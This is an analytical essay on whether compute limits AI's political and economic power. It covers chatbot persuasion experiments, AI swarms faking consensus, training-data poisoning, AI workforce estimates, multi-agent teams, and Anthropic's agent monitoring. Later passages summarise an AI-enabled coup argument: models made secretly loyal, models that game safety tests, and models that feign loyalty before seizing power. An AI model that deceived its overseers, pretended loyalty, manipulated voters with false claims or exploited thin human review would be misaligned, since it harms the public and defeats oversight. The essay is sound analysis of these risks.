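Vast computing power might still matter if only the largest models were persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

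| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but tuned differently | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

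Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, but tuning mattered more. Among models that commercial developers had tuned in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The two versions of GPT-4o differed more in persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training compute. Using personal information added little, which weakens the idea that a campaign must write different propaganda for every voter. However, a chatbot that answers people's objections is already adapting to them.

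The researchers picked replies with a *reward model*, which they had trained to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It chose each reply from at least 12 drafts, which takes extra inference. Twenty drafts of a 10,000-token conversation would cost 2 cents with a small model priced at 10 cents per million tokens. Running the reward model on every draft could easily cost several times that, because it was a version of GPT-4o.

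The 2026 experiments compared chatbots with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The chatbots shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to the chatbot raised it by 21 pence.

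The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the chatbots produced a 294-word one in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

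So more inference helps within a conversation, but people can read only a limited amount. The 2,400 tokens in a typical conversation cost about 2 cents at $10 per million. The estimate for the electorate implicitly assumes that ten conversations on the same issue would persuade someone much more than one, but neither set of experiments showed this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

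### Getting people to talk

These participants were all paid, but a real campaign has to find people and hold their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure what that costs. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On one question about college fees for illegal immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

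The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 on the first set and got 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents each for inference brings the cost to $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation has a 5 per cent chance of producing a lasting supporter, one supporter costs $74.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
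|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement with no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is an additional person who supports the policy, whether or not they change their vote.

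The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with advertising is very weak. The $53 figure includes people who typed only one message, and it rises to $73 if they are excluded. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the YouTube advertisement would keep only 1 per cent of the effect measured in the survey, while the chatbot would keep all of it. Of the 12 experts they asked about the advertisement, the lowest estimate was 1 per cent and the median was 14 per cent.

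If advertisements keep a share d of their survey effect, the cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 / (0.05 × d) = $1/d

If advertisements keep 14 per cent of their effect outside a survey, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2 per cent. Even this comparison favours chatbots, because their effect would probably shrink outside a survey too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and noticed that people who came through Meta engaged differently from the survey participants.

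The split between inference and recruitment is more reliable. Inference was 5 cents of the $3.68, so making it free would cut the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73. If a campaign could buy all 1.5 billion conversations at the Meta price, they would cost $5.5 billion, about 37 times the $150 million inference bill.

A campaign almost certainly couldn't buy that many conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, fewer than 1 per cent had a conversation of at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Advertising prices also rise near elections because rival campaigns bid for the same viewers. More chips can make inference cheaper for everyone, but they don't increase the time voters have to talk.

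A tuned model is cheap by comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations, which would cost about $135,000 at the Prolific price. A national party could easily afford that, but most individuals could not. They estimate that combining the best model, tuning and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. The best combination would therefore be about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one, so a campaign would gain more by doubling its audience.

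*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes the same argument about digital content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average.

An organisation that already has an audience can avoid much of this cost. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A small charity with its supporters' phone numbers could hold similar conversations by text for a few pence of inference each, plus the cost of the messages. It would need its supporters' permission and access to a good model, but not much compute.

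### Pretending to be a crowd

A campaign can also use AI to make an opinion look popular. It might post in a forum under thousands of names, or send a government consultation thousands of comments that seem to come from different citizens. This works without anyone agreeing to talk to a chatbot, and it takes very little inference. A hundred thousand comments of 300 words each would be about 40 million tokens, which would cost $400 at $10 per million.

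Officials could reject all of a campaign's fake comments if they required every comment to come from a verified resident. A campaign with a million model instances but only 50 usable accounts can impersonate only 50 people. Officials who judge comments by their arguments would also have little reason to care how many people repeated the same argument.

More elaborate versions need accounts that stay believable for months. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a "malicious AI swarm" as a set of agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adjust to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these personas.

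The paper's main concern is "synthetic consensus". People often form opinions by looking at what others like them seem to think. A swarm could join many separate communities, adopt the slang of each and gradually make a view look common in all of them. Older bots were easier to catch because they posted the same text or acted at the same time. A swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response, or direct thousands of personas to harass one journalist.

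Even a swarm costs little to run. Suppose 5,000 personas each read 50,000 tokens a day to keep up with their communities and write 20 posts of 100 tokens. Together they would use 260 million tokens a day. At $10 per million tokens for both reading and writing, that costs about $950,000 a year. At GPT-6 Luna's output price of 50 cents per million, it costs about $47,000. A wealthy individual could pay either amount. Keeping 5,000 accounts undetected is probably harder, and Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for suspicious patterns of coordination. They don't expect detection to catch everything, but it would force operators to spend more and take more risks.

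Accounts alone don't guarantee readers either. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence American politics on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI-generated material is now common on most social media sites, according to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, so a large volume of new posts would also have to compete with existing material for readers.

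Some operations may be aimed at software instead of human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main target is the software that collects text for training language models. If they are right, the operators hope that popular chatbots will later repeat their claims to people who would never visit the sites. The low traffic makes their inference plausible, but it doesn't show how much the chatbots have learned from the sites.

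### How much opinion changes outside the laboratory

Sceptics think these fears are exaggerated. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. Misleading content was already cheap to produce before AI, and much of it goes unread, so producing more may make little difference. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review by Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman of 49 field experiments. It found that campaign contact in general elections had minimal persuasive effects.

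The chatbots' effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision to donate. If fewer than 1 per cent of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, as the Meta advertisement suggests, a lasting shift of 1.9 points among them moves the average opinion of the whole electorate by less than 0.02 points.

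That calculation is less reassuring in a close election. A campaign could hold its conversations in the final days, before the effect has faded, aim them at the few districts that will decide the result, and repeat them. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much, since Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI.

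Schroeder and colleagues interpret the evidence from 2016 differently, arguing that the cost and slowness of human staff limited the Russian operation and that AI removes those limits. Their argument is a good reason to expect more fake accounts and faster testing of messages, but a weaker reason to expect persuasion, because the operation's narrow audience also limited it. They add that Russia also wanted to spread distrust, which an operation can do even when people discover it. Measurements of opinion and turnout would miss much of that damage, but the claim that AI swarms will cause it on a large scale is still mostly a forecast.

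The other side can't simply answer with swarms of its own, either. Schroeder and colleagues point out that outrage tends to spread further online than careful argument, and that honest campaigners won't use fake identities. If they did, readers would have even less reason to believe that the people in a discussion were real.

### Who already has the audience

Most campaigners will run short of other things before they run short of inference. The number of people who will listen is the main limit on one-to-one persuasion, while flooding a platform with messages also depends on accounts that pass as real people. A better-tuned model helps with both, but another campaign can often buy or build one too.

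The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day in 2025. Ten conversations of six turns with each of 150 million voters would take 9 billion replies, which ChatGPT would send in a little over two days at that rate. People come to these chatbots on their own and sometimes ask about politics, so the companies don't have to buy advertisements or invent personas to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

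A government that controls a popular chatbot could do the same. Nyhan and colleagues, though sceptical about persuasion, expect states to build their preferred account of events into the models their citizens use, and they expect this to be one of AI's largest political effects.

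## What does a large AI workforce add to a single agent?

A persuasion campaign runs out of people to reach long before it runs out of inference compute. An employer, by contrast, can usually find more work to assign, so a company or government with millions of AI agents might seem to have a workforce as large as a small country's. It is easier to estimate how many agents the available chips can run than what a million agents would get done that a few could not.

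### From chips to digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day, then divided by the number of tokens in a human working day.

OpenAI's daily token output can be estimated from its chips or from its users' messages. It used 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, about 44 per cent of its total. If these did useful arithmetic at 5 to 30 per cent of their full speed, as Epoch AI assumed, GPT-5 could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages make 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 per message, and adding a quarter as much again for API customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

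The number of tokens that equals a day of human work is less certain. Epoch AI used a figure of around 380 words a minute for human thought, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. The earlier range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's software work gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

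A digital worker here means an amount of output equal to one person's working day, not a running instance. At 50 tokens a second each, about 4.4 million instances running around the clock would produce 19 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's customers were already using those tokens, so the company would have had to shut down ChatGPT to put all 7 million workers on its own projects. The count also applies only to tasks that AI could do at the time.

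OpenAI has more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's total at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, split roughly evenly between research and inference. About 870,000 for inference is 1.8 times the October figure, so 7 million workers become about 13 million if nothing else changes. The uncertainty about the chips moves that only between 9 and 16 million. The choice of conversion matters far more:

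| How to convert computing into workers | Tokens per working day | Workers, October 2025 | Workers, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 145 million |
| Software tasks, lowest token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 44 million |
| Software tasks, highest token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 4.4 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | | 7 million | 13 million |
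| Arithmetic of a human brain | | 0.1 million | 0.2 million |

The brain row uses an older method, which divides the number of operations the chips perform each second by the number a brain performs, assumed to be 10¹⁵. This method doesn't use tokens.

OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Three times as many chips would support nearly 40 million workers, up from 13 million. However, agents now take on longer tasks and use more tokens. On the rough estimate made earlier, OpenAI's research staff were spending about $300 per agent-workday by August 2026. That buys 7.5 million output tokens at $40 per million. At that rate of use, the chips of late 2025 could support about 4.6 million workers instead of 13 million.

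The number of agents also depends on the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. These figures count instances across the whole world, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 13 million. Customers will be waiting to use many of those agents. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

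An AI workforce of 7 million would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but well under 1 per cent of the world's workers. It could matter much more in AI research than in the economy as a whole, because the leading AI laboratories employ only about 10,000 people, but this depends on whether adding workers speeds up research.

### What happens when agents work in teams

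If we measure an AI workforce by counting its workers, we assume that their work adds up. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with about the same compute budget as the single agent. In the first, the agents worked separately and their answers were combined. In the second, they debated as equals, and in the third, they reported to a coordinating agent. In the fourth, they had a coordinator and could also talk to each other.

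| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best team on financial analysis went from 35 to 63 per cent. That job is easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger, another the company's official filings, and a third could examine the effect on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting an item in the video game Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every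 agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up tokens.

Across all the tasks and types of team, teams performed 0.3 per cent worse on average than a single agent. They tended to do worse once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less room to improve and the overhead of coordinating stayed the same. Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to match the single agent's performance.

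These teams had at most four members, so the results don't show how a thousand agents would perform. Each team also had to share one agent's compute, which left each member less for reasoning. An actor with a data centre could give every member a full budget. That would probably reduce the losses, but it wouldn't create useful work for the second and third agents in Minecraft.

Even with a full budget each, similar agents tend to repeat one another. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, count what they call effective channels, meaning lines of reasoning that don't duplicate each other. In their simplified model, K such channels recover at least this share of the information missing from a question:

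1 − (1 − α)^K

α is the chance that one more channel finds something the others missed. The formula looks like the earlier one for repeated attempts, but K is the number of different lines of reasoning, not the number of agents. If α is 30 per cent, sixteen near-identical agents that amount to only two channels give a guarantee of 51 per cent, while six agents that reason differently give 88 per cent.

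Experiments are consistent with this. On school mathematics problems, going from 2 voting agents to 16 raised the success rate only from 86.5 to 89.7 per cent. Across seven tests, Yang and colleagues found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, though they used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and questions with one right answer. Lack of diversity isn't a problem when a thousand instances each transcribe a different page, because the work doesn't require different approaches.

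*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) goes further and tests whether a single agent can replace a team of copies. The researchers took teams in which every agent ran on the same model but had its own role, and had one agent play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. On seven sets of tasks, the single agent did about as well as the team and cost less. For example, five agents working from the same 100-page file read 500 pages in total, while a single agent reads the file once and keeps it in memory. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, and the method can't imitate a team that mixes different models. The single agent also has to play the roles one after another, so a team could still finish sooner.

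Larger teams of agents need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both token use per agent and the total rose as coordination took up more of the work. (*The Mythical Man-Month* is Fred Brooks's 1975 book about software projects, known for the claim that adding people to a late project makes it later.) Token use doesn't measure quality, and a better way of organising the agents might move the optimum well past eight. Even so, a million agents working on one application are unlikely to be a million times as useful as one.

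### Thirty thousand agents at one company

The largest documented AI workforce is at Anthropic. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If they run around the clock, they work 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

The 90,000 daily shifts are a small fraction of what Anthropic's chips could support. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of that compute went to inference, as at OpenAI, the method behind the 7 million figure would give Anthropic nearly 9 million digital workers, about 100 times as many. Paying customers presumably use most of the remaining inference capacity.

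Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). At level 4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and none had reached level 5.

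These figures show who does the work but not how much more of it gets done, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one safety research project, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, after two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of it in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's own account. The result is impressive, but the problem had a clear score, and many agents trying many things should do best on problems of that kind.

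Progress in AI as a whole is harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at two indexes that combine many benchmarks. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index, but in Anthropic's own index it appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. AI may therefore be speeding up the kind of work that agents help with most, but one model is weak evidence, and Todd was writing in May, before much of the growth in AI-led research.

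### Why output grows more slowly than the workforce

When part of a job gets faster, the rest of the job sets the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents make a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes 60 per cent of the time on a project and people spend the other 40 per cent checking the code. Agents that write code a hundred times as fast would finish the project about 2.5 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of agents couldn't exceed 2.5 times unless they also took over some of the checking. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

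Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much the limit matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain in staff productivity and the company's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, Anthropic's figure implies that AI speeds up about 51 per cent of what progress depends on, and Redwood Research's implies about 63 per cent. Even if AI made that share of the work instantaneous, overall progress would be only about 2 times as fast on Anthropic's figure and 2.7 times as fast on Redwood Research's. The formula is too rigid for research, since a laboratory with cheap labour can plan better experiments and waste fewer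 of them. Still, both sides expect progress to speed up by less than the labour does.

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding agents without adding chips leaves fewer for each agent's experiments. If Anthropic had used half of its end-2025 compute for research, 30,000 agents would have had about 20 H100-equivalents each, and 300,000 would have had about two each. In July 2026, Epoch AI argued that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well people or machines can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

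Human review can become a formality. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and people see about 50 of them, Mint reports. Leaving nearly all checking to software may be sensible, but the organisation then has to rely on that software being right.

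Anthropic concedes that no amount of intelligence can speed up some things, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or reaching an election date fixed by a constitution, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Physical work also needs machines as well as models. By one estimate, a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and mass production could bring that below $1. But today's robots can't do most of what people do with their hands.

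Work that has to be done in order benefits from faster agents, not more of them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its compute. If a proof has 100 steps, each of which takes a person a day and depends on the one before, fifty million agents thinking at human speed would still need 100 days, while one agent at 50 times that speed would need two. An actor with the right chips can therefore use large-scale compute to speed up sequential work, as long as the steps consist of thinking and not of waiting for a result.

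People also have to choose what the agents should work on. Anthropic found in its study of coding agents that they do more good work for people who understand the subject. This limit may be loosening. In Anthropic's tests, its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, gentic.news reports. At a workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts thought that automated research could bring a dramatic acceleration, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

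### The people a ruler needs

A ruler might want an AI workforce even if it were no faster than a human one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. This dependence spreads power through society. If AI systems could do the same jobs and obeyed one person, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

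The argument is about AI systems far more capable than today's, which could outperform top experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and eventually control robots that replace soldiers. It combines claims about loyalty, exclusive access and the number of AI systems, which are easier to assess separately.

Loyalty is the advantage of a large AI workforce that needs the least computing. If an illegal order needs 300 officials, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or calling a journalist, the chance that nobody does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Three hundred instances of one model share the same training, so they will tend to comply together or refuse together, and whoever controls the training makes that decision for all of them.

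The loyalty could also be secret. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with AI staff and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation does the same to its successor, and eventually an army buys one. Careful testing by the army might come too late, because the models would already be trying to pass the tests. Davidson and colleagues say that current models can learn to deceive their users, but only in basic ways that are easy to discover.

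**Exclusive access** means that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. It matters most for hacking into military systems or designing new weapons, where the outcome depends on being ahead of the defenders. Forethought expects such abilities to stay inside a few projects, and perhaps with a few people inside those projects, as training costs rise and AI replaces the researchers who now need access. It argues that different groups could keep one another in check if everyone had the same abilities, which is a reason to share strong models with several independent organisations. However, sharing does little about AI loyalty, because citizens with their own excellent model still can't refuse an order that a president gives directly to the government's AI agents.

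The **number** of agents matters up to a point. Replacing two million office staff with agents would cost a government $4 to $40 billion a year, twice the earlier estimate for one million. Once agents filled every job, adding more would do little to increase loyalty or obedience. A military coup may need fewer agents than there are jobs to fill, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

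The paper's own numbers are much larger. It calculates that an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. By the same measure, OpenAI's inference chips could have run about 200,000 copies at the end of 2025. If that capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 50 million copies by the end of 2030, or about 200 million if it quadrupled. Reaching billions would take faster growth, better use of the chips, or most of the research compute as well, but the political argument holds with fewer copies than that.

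The routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe rely on these ingredients to different degrees:

| Route | Loyalty | Exclusive access | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing officials with obedient agents | Essential | Helpful | Enough to fill the jobs |
| Military AI that openly obeys one person | Essential | Helpful | Enough to deter other units |
| Military AI with a hidden loyalty | Essential | Helps to hide it | Enough to deter other units |
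| Hacking an army's AI systems | Gained by the hack | Essential | Enough to attack many systems at once |
| Secretly building a private robot army | Essential | Essential | Large, including factories |

### Would the workforce obey?

An AI workforce might be less obedient than the officials it replaced. If developers trained models to follow the law and one copy refused an order, every other copy would refuse it too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models this way, but doubt that it will happen by default, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to specify when a model should defy them. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law is, and a model may not know enough to judge. A war could also push an army to deploy AI systems before anyone has decided when they should refuse orders.

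The opposite worry is that nobody will control the models well enough to make them loyal to anyone. Making an AI system reliably pursue its owner's goals is an unsolved problem, for a would-be dictator as much as for a well-meaning company. This makes a coup harder, but someone could still stage one with models that only pretend to be loyal, and it might succeed for a while before the models took power themselves.

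People can also easily overestimate how soon any of this could happen. Claude led 26 per cent of the research at Anthropic, but it did so under human supervision and among staff who know how to use it. An army or a tax office would probably adopt AI more slowly. But a leader wouldn't have to replace everybody. The Decoder reports a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If a ministry shrank in the same way, its leader could choose the remaining 100 people for their loyalty, and only they could refuse orders.

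A ruler with no human staff would still depend on whoever controls the chips. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. An executive plotting with a loyal AI workforce would therefore depend on companies that could cut it off, as Microsoft cut off some of the services it had been selling to Unit 8200. A head of state could try to seize the data centres, but would still need technicians to keep them running and suppliers to replace the chips that fail.

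## Who holds the compute, and what can those with less of it do?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All except Meta rent some of their capacity to other companies, so an AI developer can use a great deal of compute while owning hardly any. Individuals and small organisations can rent too. They could also pool the computers they already have, or get a share of publicly funded capacity.

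### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owns the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of that. Much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to software that recommends posts and advertisements. Epoch AI has also estimated how much the five developers with the most compute were using, whoever owned it:

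| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the five had 51 per cent, so the paper's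 conclusion is likely but not certain.

Ownership of compute is therefore very concentrated, but its use is less so. Five companies acting together could turn away most of the world's customers. Smaller developers, companies hosting open-weight models, and researchers in biology and robotics all account for part of the other half of its use.

The leaders' share may not stay that low. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

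20% × (4/3)^t

In a naive illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies' combined share of compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. To sustain that growth, the whole industry would soon have to build chips much faster, because the two companies would run out of capacity to take over from others.

Even direct competitors rent compute to each other. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second data centre for up to $15 billion a year.

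### China has good models and few chips

China comes closest to a natural experiment in having capable models without much compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese developers trailed by several months or more. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the gap at weeks.

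Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a shortage of chips limits how widely a country can deploy AI more than it limits the country's ability to build one good model. He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but can't make many products or supply a large market. Training one leading model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so China can do it, but then has less compute left for running the model, for other companies' models and for experiments. Heim describes AI systems as "virtual employees" and says that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can employ about ten times as many.

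His own chart gives the United States 77 per cent of compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6 to 1 rather than 10 to 1. Later estimates are higher. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study's projection of 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter restrictions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
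|---|---|---|
| Heim's chart, 2025 | American and Chinese shares of compute | 6 to 1 |
| Heim's text, 2025 | "Roughly 10 times" | 10 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Five American companies (over 70%) and all Chinese companies (just over 5%) | About 14 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic, May 2026 | Compute available to each country under tighter controls | 11 to 1 |

Epoch AI's count leaves out smuggled chips and the compute Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates how much compute they can use. It may also miss some of Huawei's chips. Heim estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unwittingly made Huawei chip parts equivalent to about 1 million H100s, nearly as much as Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese companies. Perhaps many of those parts hadn't yet been made into working chips.

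### Have Chinese companies run short?

Some Chinese developers have clearly run short of compute. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand had come close to its capacity. Many users also found the model noticeably slower than its American rivals. In November DeepSeek capped free use of its chatbot, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes people reaching their daily limit in under two hours. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that several developers were looking to office tools and other applications for growth while their models improved more slowly.

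Prices rose as well. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* reports that Tencent's cloud business raised the price of its core models by more than 430 per cent in March 2026. ByteDance doubled the price of its Doubao model in June. Zhipu's prices rose 83 per cent in a quarter, and customers still made more than four times as many calls.

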